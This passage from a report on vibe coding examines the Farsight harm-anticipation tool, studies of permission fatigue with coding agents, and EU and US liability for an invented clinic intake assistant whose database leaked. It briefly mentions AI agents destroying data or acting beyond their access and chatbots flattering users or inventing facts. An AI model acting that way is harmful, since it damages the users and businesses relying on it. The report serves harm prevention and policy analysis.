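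Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells protection against such damage, and a count of failures does not show how many agents worked safely. A garden centre manager who loses his orders can't expect a chief executive to respond over the weekend, and he may never post about the loss, so the count may also miss cases like his.

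## Farsight: warning builders about harms while they write a prompt

A well-timed question might have led Lemkin's team to check whether its test and live data shared a database. Farsight, a research tool from Google, is meant to get people thinking, while they are still writing a prompt, about what could go wrong. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe how they designed the tool and tested it with 42 people.

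Farsight began with a design study of ten Google employees who had already used PromptMaker. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, the practice of finding and reducing harms from AI systems, and none of them usually considered harms when writing prompts. Three of the four with that expertise did. One of the six, a software engineer, used compliance tools only when required to and found harms hard to picture without knowing how people would use the product.

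Ten people from one company can't show how common this is, but teachers who build chatbots seem to have a similar blind spot. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) examined 214 chatbots made by educators, mostly for students. Of these, 27 used an unedited template prompt. The other 187 prompts covered what the bot should do more often than what it should not do, and mentioned ethical considerations even less often. Some of these teachers may have thought about harms without writing them down.

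### How the tool works

Farsight runs alongside the window where the builder writes a prompt. Each time she runs the prompt, Farsight compares it with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. Farsight measures how close the prompt's embedding is to each report's and sorts the reports into irrelevant, remotely relevant and moderately relevant. A symbol above the prompt shows how many reports fall into the last two groups and stands out more as the alert level rises.

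The count is only a rough guide to risk because it measures resemblance to past news. The garden centre manager's instruction to rank CVs would probably match many reports, since journalists have written a lot about biased hiring, but a prompt with an unreported danger might match none.

Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the headlines of up to 30 matching reports. Below them, the sidebar lists possible uses of the tool, each with one possible harm. A language model writes these uses and harms, and sorts the uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses (in medicine or law, for example) and misuse.

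From there the builder can open a tree diagram. She first corrects a short summary of her tool, then clicks on it to see possible uses, the people each use affects, and the harms those people might suffer. She can rewrite, delete or add any item, and have the model redo everything that branches from it. She can also rate each harm's severity and export the tree. Empty boxes contain short cues, such as "increased labor?", to help her think of harms the model has missed.

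One prompt in the evaluation was for a maths tutor. Farsight suggested that students without the app might feel left behind, and that scammers might use it to explain investment schemes to their victims. Participants disagreed about whether the second idea was useful or absurd.

Farsight analyzes only the prompt, so it can't find an open database, as an automatic security scan might, or test whether an assistant treats similar applicants alike.

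### A teacher who drops her writing tutor

Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with Rosa, an invented American teacher who has moved to Vietnam. She is the only English teacher at a poorly funded high school there and can't keep up with the marking, so she writes a prompt for an assistant that comments on students' essays.

The symbol shows a warning, and Rosa opens the sidebar. The news reports are mostly about students who cheat with AI, not teachers who mark with it. But one of the suggested uses, giving feedback on student writing, is what she has in mind. The harm listed with it is that students may feel the feedback isn't personal, which she had never considered.

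In the tree, Rosa rates this harm as very severe and deletes another about teachers losing their jobs. The cue about increased labour makes her wonder whether checking the AI's comments would take longer than marking the essays herself. She is also unsure about the school's legal liability. She decides that the harms outweigh the convenience, stops work on the tutor and exports the tree to discuss with her colleagues.

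It is hard to tell whether Rosa made the right decision. The tree has no branch for benefits or for what happens if she builds nothing. If her students now wait three weeks for comments, impersonal feedback the next day might still help them. She could also have answered her question about workload in an evening by running ten old essays through the assistant and timing her checks of the results.

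### Testing Farsight with 42 people

All the participants in the evaluation worked at Google and had written prompts before. Half were software engineers and nine were product managers. The others included linguists, AI researchers and a marketing specialist.

The researchers compared Farsight with a written guide, which combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harms with a published list of 20 types of harm. They also tested Farsight Lite, which has the symbol and the sidebar but no tree. Each participant worked through three or four tasks, listing who might suffer harm from an AI feature and how:

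| Task | AI feature | Help available | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Detector of toxic text | Farsight, Farsight Lite or the guide | 25 minutes |
| 3 | Article summariser | None | 10 minutes |
| 4 (28 people) | Maths tutor | A different tool from task 2 | 25 minutes |

The study had six groups of seven people. Two groups started with Farsight, two with Farsight Lite and two with the guide. One Farsight group and one Farsight Lite group stopped after the third task. The other Farsight and Farsight Lite groups switched to the guide for the fourth task, while the two guide groups switched to Farsight or Farsight Lite.

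Comparing the first and third tasks shows whether people became better at finding harms on their own:

| Tool used in task 2 | Average change in number of harms | Change in likelihood and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 | Not significant |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 | Not significant |
| Written guide | −0.14 | Not significant |

Both increases were statistically significant. The guide group's result suggests that practice alone doesn't explain them. However, Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired three people before the third task, which would make Farsight look better by comparison.

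While using the tools, participants listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This difference is less impressive because Farsight wrote many of the harms, and participants only had to pick those they agreed with and would report to colleagues. People with the guide had to think of every harm themselves.

Seven raters scored all 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters for each harm. Neither version of Farsight differed significantly from the guide on these scores. Four of the raters had co-written the paper, but they did not know which tool a participant had used.

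The ratings are too unreliable to establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the quality of the harms stayed the same. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored the severity of this harm 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With ratings this inconsistent, the quality of the harms could have risen or fallen without the ratings showing it.

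The researchers write in their discussion that the full version was more effective than Farsight Lite on all measures. Their results contradict this, since Lite users had the larger increase in harms identified, although with only 14 people per tool the difference could easily be chance. The tree did seem to change which harms people thought of. After using it, more participants considered harms that follow from other harms, and harms to people who never use the product, like the brother in the maths tutor's word problem. One participant first thought about how to protect the AI company and ended up thinking about the product's users.

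This is good evidence that Farsight helps technology workers list more harms a few minutes after using it. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasts or whether anyone built a safer tool as a result. They also say that people who know less about AI, such as teachers and students, need to be studied separately. A Google product manager who spots a privacy problem probably has a colleague to ask about it, but the garden centre manager may not.

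During the study, Farsight also offered no help with preventing the harms it listed. One participant felt scared and overwhelmed by them, and another felt anxious about misuse that was hard to stop. Some thought of remedies on their own, such as letting people appeal when the toxicity detector removes their posts. After the study, the team added links to safety resources, which appear when a builder exports the tree. The garden centre manager would need more specific advice, because a warning that his CV assistant may be biased is of little use unless he also learns to remove the applicants' names.

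### Later aids for anticipating harm

*RiskLens* (2026) describes several related tools, including ExploreGen, which suggests uses for an AI product and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. *Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Farsight's approach to focus on privacy and added a step for planning remedies. In that step, the model generates questions for the builder to answer, such as how users could delete their data.

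Lee and colleagues tested Privy with 24 people who develop AI products but are not privacy experts. Half used a version in which a language model made suggestions, and half used a written template with the same steps. Thirteen privacy experts then judged the resulting reports without knowing which version each participant used. On a six-point scale, the risks identified scored 5.1 for relevance in the model group and 4.1 in the template group. The plans scored 4.4 in the model group and 3.4 in the template group for how well they dealt with the risks. Some participants copied the model's suggestions unchanged, so the scores partly reflect how well the model writes.

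Participants were more confident in their plans than the experts were. They rated their plans as effective for 78% of the risks, while the experts gave an average score of 3.9, just short of "slightly agree". Participants found the two versions about equally useful, but the experts saw a clear difference in the results. So a builder may feel that such an aid has helped and still have a weak plan.

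Multiple-choice questions may suit beginners better than a blank form. In *PrivacyAkinator* (2026), a language model writes such questions about a particular product. With it, the 24 participants, most of whom considered themselves beginners in privacy, covered an average of 28.9 design decisions, 47% more than with the comparison tool. The maths tutor might never think to say how long her site should keep pupils' photos, but she could choose between a day, a month and a year. Such questions could help with the largest group of flaws that Deng and colleagues found, in which nobody had asked for a necessary protection. However, the PrivacyAkinator study measured what people wrote down, without requiring them to build anything.

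A builder also has to care enough to read the suggestions. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed a technology organisation where many data scientists ignored the forms for assessing harm. One team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The researchers then asked 29 practitioners, many not especially interested in responsible AI, to look for harms in their own projects, first unaided and then with AI-written stories about what could go wrong.

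People who got ordinary stories mostly skimmed them, and their time rose only from 7.5 minutes on the first task to 8.3 on the second. The other group got stories that the researchers designed to be concrete and surprising. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs neglects the lift a disabled employee depends on, because hardly anyone else uses it. This group's time rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes. They also added an average of 1.4 new categories of harm, compared with 0.3 among people who got ordinary stories.

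People can take extra time because they are confused as well as because they are interested, and the surprising stories were slightly less relevant to the products they described. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that Farsight's one-sentence descriptions of harms may not hold the attention of people who haven't volunteered for a study.

### Whether people behaved differently

Nahar and colleagues contacted 25 of their participants two months later, and nine replied. The six who had read surprising stories described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had read ordinary stories reported a concrete change to their work. These reports are encouraging, but people who had done something were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked their answers.

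Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested warnings in everyday use, but with chatbot users rather than builders. They recruited 45 people who used AI chatbots for at least an hour a day and had them install a browser extension. A second model checked each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as invented facts, flattery or excessive confidence. The extension recorded the findings silently for a week, then displayed them for a second week.

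Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not clearly change how they used chatbots. Their average rating of chatbots' correctness fell slightly, from 4.07 to 3.87 out of 5, while their concern about specific risks, such as harmful advice, did not rise. Of the warnings they assessed, they rated 67% as helpful. Participants received a bonus for this feedback, so they probably read the warnings more carefully than other people would.

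Privacy controls inside a chatbot had a similarly modest effect in a small study of students, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026). Eight students said they wanted such tools. When asked afterwards how they would protect sensitive information, two students mentioned turning off the chatbot's memory and one mentioned opting out of sharing content.

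In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) had ten people with no technical background fix unsafe settings in OpenClaw. Of the participants in these studies, they most resemble the maths tutor. OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on a person's own computer, where it can read files and run commands. When participants typed "safe check", an add-on called Aegis4All listed the unsafe settings. It could then add safety rules to the agent's instructions and guide participants through the fixes.

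The group's average score for security knowledge and attitudes rose from 3.29 to 3.61 out of 5, and seven of the ten people improved. The guides confused one participant, who completed only some of the repairs. Confidence in changing settings was the lowest-scoring item before and after. The study had no comparison group. The participants made the repairs because the researchers asked them to, so the study can't show whether they would run the check at home.

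Like Lemkin's freeze, Aegis4All's rule that the agent must ask before a risky operation is only an instruction. Its limit on who can message the agent is a stronger protection because it is a setting.

### Warnings that people click away

In its second week, the browser extension flagged 44% of replies, or about 34 per person, of which only about three were high-severity. Wang and colleagues compare the problem of frequent minor warnings to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff stop reacting because most alarms don't require action. They designed Farsight's symbol to stay unobtrusive unless a prompt seems risky, but they can't tell from a single session whether people would still notice it after a month.

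Experience with coding agents suggests that many people would not read Farsight's warnings carefully. These agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read such requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking permission, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

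Professionals do this too. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that among people reviewing AI agents' code whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65% became more likely to approve.

Even a careful reader may not understand a permission request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a command that looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. The garden centre manager has no way of judging that command, but he could judge a message like "This will delete all orders from your live shop", especially if it included whether he could get them back. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action can be undone.

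Platforms can also limit what a careless click allows. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a boundary, such as one folder or one group of email addresses. The 16 participants granted lasting permissions more often than with ordinary permission requests, but every permission had a limit. If a coding platform worked this way, the manager could click "Always Allow" to dismiss a request to delete test orders, and the agent would still need his permission to touch the real ones.

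## Who is answerable in law: a clinic's intake assistant under EU rules

Warnings and permission limits prevent only some harm. When a tool leaks people's data or gives dangerous advice, the law determines who must report it and who must pay. None of the main EU laws mentions vibe coding. Each defines its own legal roles, so a builder can hold several at once without having heard of any of them.

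In this invented example, a private medical practice in the EU has two doctors and a receptionist. The receptionist, who spends her mornings taking calls from patients who want same-day appointments, asks a platform's coding agent to build an intake assistant. Patients answer questions about their symptoms in a chat window on the practice's website. A language model summarises the answers and suggests "today", "this week" or "routine", and the receptionist books the appointment. The doctors are happy with the tool. Four months later, a security researcher emails to say that anyone can read the database because it has no row-level access rules. The database holds the symptoms of 2,000 patients, including Irena, who mentioned a pregnancy that her employer doesn't know about.

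### Who controls the patients' data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes controllers from processors. A controller decides the purposes and means (roughly, the why and how) of processing personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

The practice is the controller, even though the receptionist made most of the choices, because she made them as an employee. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, an organisation is normally responsible for what its staff do with data as part of its work. The receptionist would become a controller herself if she used the patients' details for her own purposes, such as promoting a friend's clinic.

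The doctors can't excuse themselves by saying they never looked at the database. In April 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German legal publisher juris that a controller can't escape liability just by blaming someone who acted under its authority.

The platform stores the records for the practice, so it is a processor. The model provider is also a processor if it only answers the assistant's requests. If it also trains its models on patients' messages for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that use. heyData's *Vibe coding in the enterprise* points out that employees who build apps usually don't know where the data go or whether a provider trains on them. The GDPR requires a contract with each processor, and the receptionist may have clicked through consumer terms that don't include one.

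The coding agent makes these roles less clear. Under the Board's guidance, a processor may choose technical details such as which software to use, but the controller must decide which data to collect, how long to keep them and who may see them. The receptionist's description specified none of this, so the agent decided. That probably does not make the platform a controller as well, though a lawyer could argue that it does. The platform has no purpose of its own in asking about Irena's symptoms, and the practice adopted the agent's choices by putting the assistant online. However, the practice did not know what those choices were, and the Board completed its guidance in 2021, before people built software this way.

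### What the practice had to do before and after the leak

The practice may use health data to provide care, but it must choose security measures that match the risk. As the controller, it must also ensure that, by default, personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people. Its open database clearly breaches that rule. The GDPR places these duties on the practice, but its preamble only encourages software makers to design products that help their customers comply. As a processor, the platform has its own duty to keep the data secure. It is unclear whether that duty covers access rules that its agent wrote for a customer or only the servers they run on.

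The practice almost certainly needed a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the safeguards against them. Privacy authorities generally expect one when at least two warning signs are present, and the assistant has several, including health data, vulnerable people and a new technology that scores them. The assessment makes people think about harms before release, as Farsight does, but it is compulsory. Privado's *Governing vibe coded apps* says builders miss it because companies attach such reviews to steps in professional software development that a vibe coder skips. Privado and heyData both sell privacy services and gain from pointing out such gaps, but a receptionist could easily skip those steps.

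If the researcher's email arrives at five o'clock on a Friday, the practice has until five on Monday to notify the national privacy authority. The GDPR allows 72 hours from when a controller becomes aware of a breach, and weekends count. The practice could skip this notice only if the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. This one probably creates a high risk, so the practice must also tell the patients without undue delay. It has to describe what leaked and the likely consequences, and it will need the platform's access logs to do so.

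The Board has drafted a common template for notifying authorities, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Data Protection Update* (2026). The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only when the risk is high. These proposed GDPR changes were still under negotiation in August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They would give the practice an extra day, but it would probably still have to notify the authority.

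Irena can claim compensation even if she has lost no money. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, and that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 each might be appropriate for people who had only lost control of their data in a leak from Facebook. At that rate, claims from all 2,000 patients would cost the practice €200,000, and a court might award more for health data.

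If the platform also broke its duties as a processor, Irena could claim the full amount from either company. Whichever paid could then recover the other's share.

### The same builder at home

Suppose the receptionist also builds an app that reminds her father to take his tablets, and only she and her sister can open it. The GDPR does not apply to her here, because it exempts people who process data for purely personal or household activities. The exemption does not cover the platform, which must still protect her father's data.

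In 2003, the Court of Justice ruled that this exemption does not cover web pages open to an indefinite number of people. Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden who had taken a computer course, had built pages about her fellow volunteers. One page mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time, and the court ruled that the injury was health data. Lindqvist was an amateur who meant no harm, but that did not change her status under the law. If the receptionist made her father's medication list public, she could lose the exemption too.

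### When a builder becomes a provider

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places most of its duties on providers. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

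The clinic is both provider and deployer, because it had the assistant developed, put it on its own website and uses it every day. The Austrian regulator RTR confirms that one party can hold several roles. According to Agent Liability EU, an unofficial guide, an organisation can be a provider even if it builds a system only for itself. Cybersecurity & Compliance, a specialist's website, notes that a lack of technical skill doesn't change an organisation's role.

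The result would probably be the same if the receptionist had written instructions for an existing chatbot instead. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company can become the provider of a general-purpose AI system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then give the new one the information it needs, unless the original provider has clearly said that its system must not be made high-risk.

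A third version of the assistant might not be an AI system under the Act. The coding agent could write fixed rules, such as "chest pain means a same-day appointment", which the finished app would apply without a language model. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes those that follow rules defined solely by people. The wording does not clearly address rules written by an AI, so it is safer for the practice to assume that the Act might apply.

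If the receptionist sold the assistant to three other practices under the name "QuickIntake", she would become its provider and the other practices would be deployers. If she also hosted their patients' records, she would become their data processor.

### Whether ranking urgency makes the assistant high-risk

The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes emergency healthcare triage, which means deciding which patients need help first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples on either side of the line:

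| What the system does | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Schedules medical appointments | Not high-risk under this point |
| Prioritises patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Assesses how urgent messages to a mental health crisis service are | High-risk |
| Gives emergency responders facts about casualties without ranking them | Exempt |

The practice's assistant falls between the first two rows because it schedules appointments but uses symptoms to decide who goes first. The practice could point out that it is not an emergency service and that the draft exempts scheduling because scheduling doesn't relate to life-threatening emergencies. But some patients with chest pain will use the chat window instead of calling an ambulance. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) says a use can count as part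 of a system's purpose if it is reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not clearly excluded it.

The wording on the practice's website therefore matters. "Tell us your symptoms and find out how soon you need to be seen" sounds like triage. "Request a routine appointment here, and call 112 in an emergency" is easier to defend as scheduling, provided that the assistant behaves that way. Having the receptionist approve each suggestion would not change the classification. According to Osborne Clarke, human review is a duty for high-risk systems and doesn't take a system out of that category.

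The practice could also remove the urgency ranking and use the assistant only to record symptoms for a nurse to read. That would be much safer legally, but the practice would lose the feature that saves the most time. The guidelines aren't binding, and a September 2026 copy of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described them as a draft.

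EU data protection law also matters here, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with significant effects that a computer makes alone. OwnYourAI's *Regulating AI-Driven Triage* summarises research that found fully automated triage hard to justify under that article. The receptionist makes the final decision here, but in a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be a decision if others rely on it heavily. If she follows the assistant's suggestion every time, the practice's system may legally count as automated.

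### Whether it is a medical device

Software can be a medical device even if it never touches a patient, as long as its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. According to Validaitor, which sells AI compliance software, the manufacturer's website, sales material and manual all count as evidence of that intention. A booking form has no medical purpose, but an assistant that interprets Irena's symptoms to decide how quickly she needs a doctor may well have one.

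Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent assessor has to approve devices in these classes. Health institutions that make devices for their own patients can qualify for an exception, but the conditions include having a quality management system and justifying why they didn't buy an equivalent product. A tool that a receptionist built in an afternoon is unlikely to meet those conditions.

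A device that needs an independent assessor is also high-risk under the AI Act. The lawyer Nils Lölfing says this covers roughly Class IIa and above, but not simple Class I devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*). Osborne Clarke reads the draft guidelines more strictly and warns that makers of Class I software can't use self-certification to argue that it isn't high-risk. For emergency triage tools that are also medical devices, it expects duties under both the AI Act and medical device law to apply.

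### What applies now and what comes later

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers will then have to meet requirements including risk management, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. The practice would struggle to document code that nobody there has read, although it could ask an AI to draft a description for a professional to check.

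Small companies get a simpler version of the quality management duty. Most of the standards that would show them how to comply are still missing. Only one had been published by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament keeps up to date.

Some duties already apply. The practice must take steps to help its staff understand AI, though it doesn't have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the postponement did not affect this duty. The chat window should therefore display a notice that Irena is writing to an AI.

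Medical device law applies now as well. If the assistant is a device, the practice can't wait until 2028 to deal with it.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that is lawfully in service before its deadline can stay in use without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. That rule suits a system that stays the same for years, but the receptionist can change the assistant at any time by typing a new request. Changing a button's colour shouldn't matter, but changing how the assistant ranks patients could bring all the duties into force.

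### Liability for injuries from 9 December 2026

Suppose Irena also tells the assistant about a severe headache and blurred vision. In pregnancy, these can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The assistant suggests "routine", the receptionist books an appointment for the following week, and Irena suffers a stroke.

The practice may be liable for negligence under national law, but Irena will also be able to claim under the new Product Liability Directive. The directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not at fault. It counts software as a product, even when the software runs on a remote server. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The practice's existing assistant would come under the older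 rules unless somebody substantially modified it after that date.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one designed or made, puts their name on one, or makes one for their own use. The practice fits this description because it uses the assistant in its business. The directive excuses defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available when the product came out. The practice can't defend itself by saying that nobody there understands software, because this test doesn't depend on what the manufacturer knew.

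Irena still has to show that the assistant was defective and caused her injury. If the technology is too complex for her to do so, a court can presume a defect or a causal link under certain conditions. A court can also order the practice to disclose evidence about how the assistant works, and may presume a defect if it doesn't. This puts the practice in a very weak position, because it is the manufacturer but has never seen the assistant's code.

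The platform's position is less certain. Its agent wrote the code, so Irena could argue that the platform developed the product. The platform would answer that it supplied a tool, and that a company selling hammers doesn't manufacture the shelves built with them. That comparison is weak, because the agent chose how to build the product. The model provider might be liable as the maker of a defective component, since the assistant can't rank anyone without the model. No court has tested these arguments, because the new rules don't apply yet.

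| Party | GDPR | AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | Acts for the practice | Acts for the practice | Acts for the practice |
| Practice | Controller | Provider and deployer | Manufacturer |
| Platform | Processor | Provider of its coding agent, probably not of the assistant | Unclear, possibly a manufacturer |
| Model provider | Processor, or controller if it trains on the data for itself | Provider of the model | Possibly the maker of a component |

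The directive would not help Irena with the leak itself. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for things people use professionally. According to its preamble, neither a breach of privacy nor discrimination is enough by itself, so an applicant ranked unfairly by the garden centre manager's CV assistant couldn't use it either. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) tells German consumers that they can claim for data loss, but that means destroyed data, not data that a stranger has copied.

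Where Irena lives matters too, because each country has to write the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient might have to rely on the old law or, in some cases, seek compensation from the state.

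Januschewsky works in communications, builds tools with Claude Code and is about to test an app with outside users. Januschewsky considers the new liability rules more important than the AI Act for small businesses that make their own software. That seems right for most of them, since few will build anything high-risk but many will publish an app that could hurt someone. A manufacturer can also become liable for failing to supply security updates while it still controls the software, so a builder can't simply stop maintaining an app that people are using.

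### Reporting security flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. They must also send a final report, within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability or within a month for a severe incident.

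The practice probably doesn't have to file any of these. The Act covers products supplied commercially, which leaves out hobby projects and tools for a company's own use. An ordinary website is not usually a product under the Act, and medical devices are exempt because they have their own rules. Even for a product the Act covers, a friendly researcher's discovery of a flaw would not make it an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires evidence that someone has used the flaw maliciously.

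The Act could cover QuickIntake if the receptionist sold it as a phone app that patients download. The app would then be a product, and the Act would also cover the server she built to run it. Many of the open databases and public pages in the earlier cases belonged to websites, so the Act would have done little about them.

### What platform terms can and can't shift

Platforms use their terms to make builders responsible. When Lovable objected to the 2025 vulnerability entry, it argued that each customer had accepted responsibility for protecting the data in their app. On that view, the practice is responsible for the leak. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 require users to check output before relying on it, with human review where appropriate, and prohibit using output about a person to make medical or other important decisions about them. The practice would therefore breach its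 contract with OpenAI if it used ChatGPT to rank Irena.

Such terms can affect who ultimately pays, because a platform may use them to limit how much the practice can recover from it, subject to national contract law. A term that bans using the tool for medical decisions might also help a model provider argue that it had ruled out high-risk uses and so owes the practice less assistance under the AI Act.

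But Irena never agreed to these terms, so they can't take away her rights. The practice remains the controller whatever it signs, and the platform keeps its own duties as a processor. The Product Liability Directive also bars manufacturers from excluding their liability to injured people by contract. If a court decided that the platform was a manufacturer, a clause making the builder solely responsible would not protect the platform against her claim.

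### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, but it does have one for health data, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It requires most medical practices to protect patients' records and to sign a special contract with any company that stores them. After a leak, the practice must notify patients within 60 days of discovering it, and a leak of 2,000 records would also require a prompt report to the federal health department. HIPAA usually does not cover the maker of a symptom diary that has no connection with a clinic. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has a separate breach notification rule for many health apps.

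In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed claims that the chatbot app Character.AI was defective to proceed. That case involved a commercial chatbot company, so it offers little guidance for a practice that built an assistant for itself. Events in the US can also affect the European practice if its platform keeps data there. According to Simmons & Simmons, a Supreme Court ruling on the removal of Federal Trade Commission members threatens the agreement that many companies rely on to transfer data from the EU to the US.

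### What regulators have addressed

Regulators have started to issue guidance on coding agents and similar tools. In March 2026, Hong Kong's privacy regulator warned about agents with extensive access to a computer, and Chinese standards bodies consulted on security guidelines for agents like OpenClaw, according to Clifford Chance's *Tech Policy Unit Horizon Scanner Mar 2026* (2026). Japan's financial regulator and Türkiye's data protection authority also covered agents in their guidance.

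This guidance is more useful for incidents like Lemkin's, where an agent had too much access, than for the practice's leak. But a privacy authority can already investigate an open database of symptoms under the GDPR, which applies in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The authority can fine the practice or order it to take the assistant offline.

### Where responsibility should lie

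Lovable, Wix and other platforms argue that builders should be responsible because they choose what to publish. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026), a guide for doctors who make their own software, similarly tells those who use general chatbots that they must check all the code for errors and security flaws. Making builders responsible gives them a reason to be careful, and they know best what the tool is for. But *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) warns that non-technical users may lack both the skills and the incentive to evaluate code. The receptionist couldn't follow the guide's advice, so making her responsible for checking code would do more to assign blame than to prevent the leak.

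The GDPR in effect makes the employer responsible when staff build tools for work. The clinic profits from the assistant, can pay for a review and is easier to sue than a receptionist. heyData and Privado assume the same in their advice to companies. But an employer can't review an app it has never heard of, such as the ward manager's shift planner. Strict liability might encourage employers to look for such apps, but it might also lead them to ban the tools, and staff could then hide what they build.

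Masad of Replit and Zvi of Red Access both argue that novices can't be expected to manage security, which implies that platforms should do more. Deng and colleagues also want coding agents to run the checks that users can't. A platform can often prevent a leak more easily than anyone else, but it still needs the builder to explain who should see which records. If platforms were liable for every injury, they might refuse to build anything related to health, including the tablet reminder for the receptionist's father. A narrower duty to keep databases and pages private until the builder opens them would avoid much of this problem.

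Others think the parties share responsibility. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (2025) argues that mixed authorship can create responsibility gaps, where it is unclear whether the developer or the tool is at fault for a bug. Shared responsibility fits the practice's leak, which resulted from an incomplete description, a careless agent and a lack of review. But if everyone is partly responsible, each can wait for the others to act, and Irena may have to work out who did what before she can claim anything. The GDPR largely solves her problem by letting her claim the whole amount from any company that shares the blame, but it doesn't settle who should have checked the database.

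In 2022, the European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases that product liability doesn't cover, such as discrimination, but it later withdrew them. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, which nobody would excuse as innovative.

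A right to compensation is worth little if the liable party can't pay. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their insurance covers the new software risks. The practice's malpractice policy probably covers a doctor who misreads Irena's symptoms, but the doctors should ask whether it also covers an assistant that their receptionist built.
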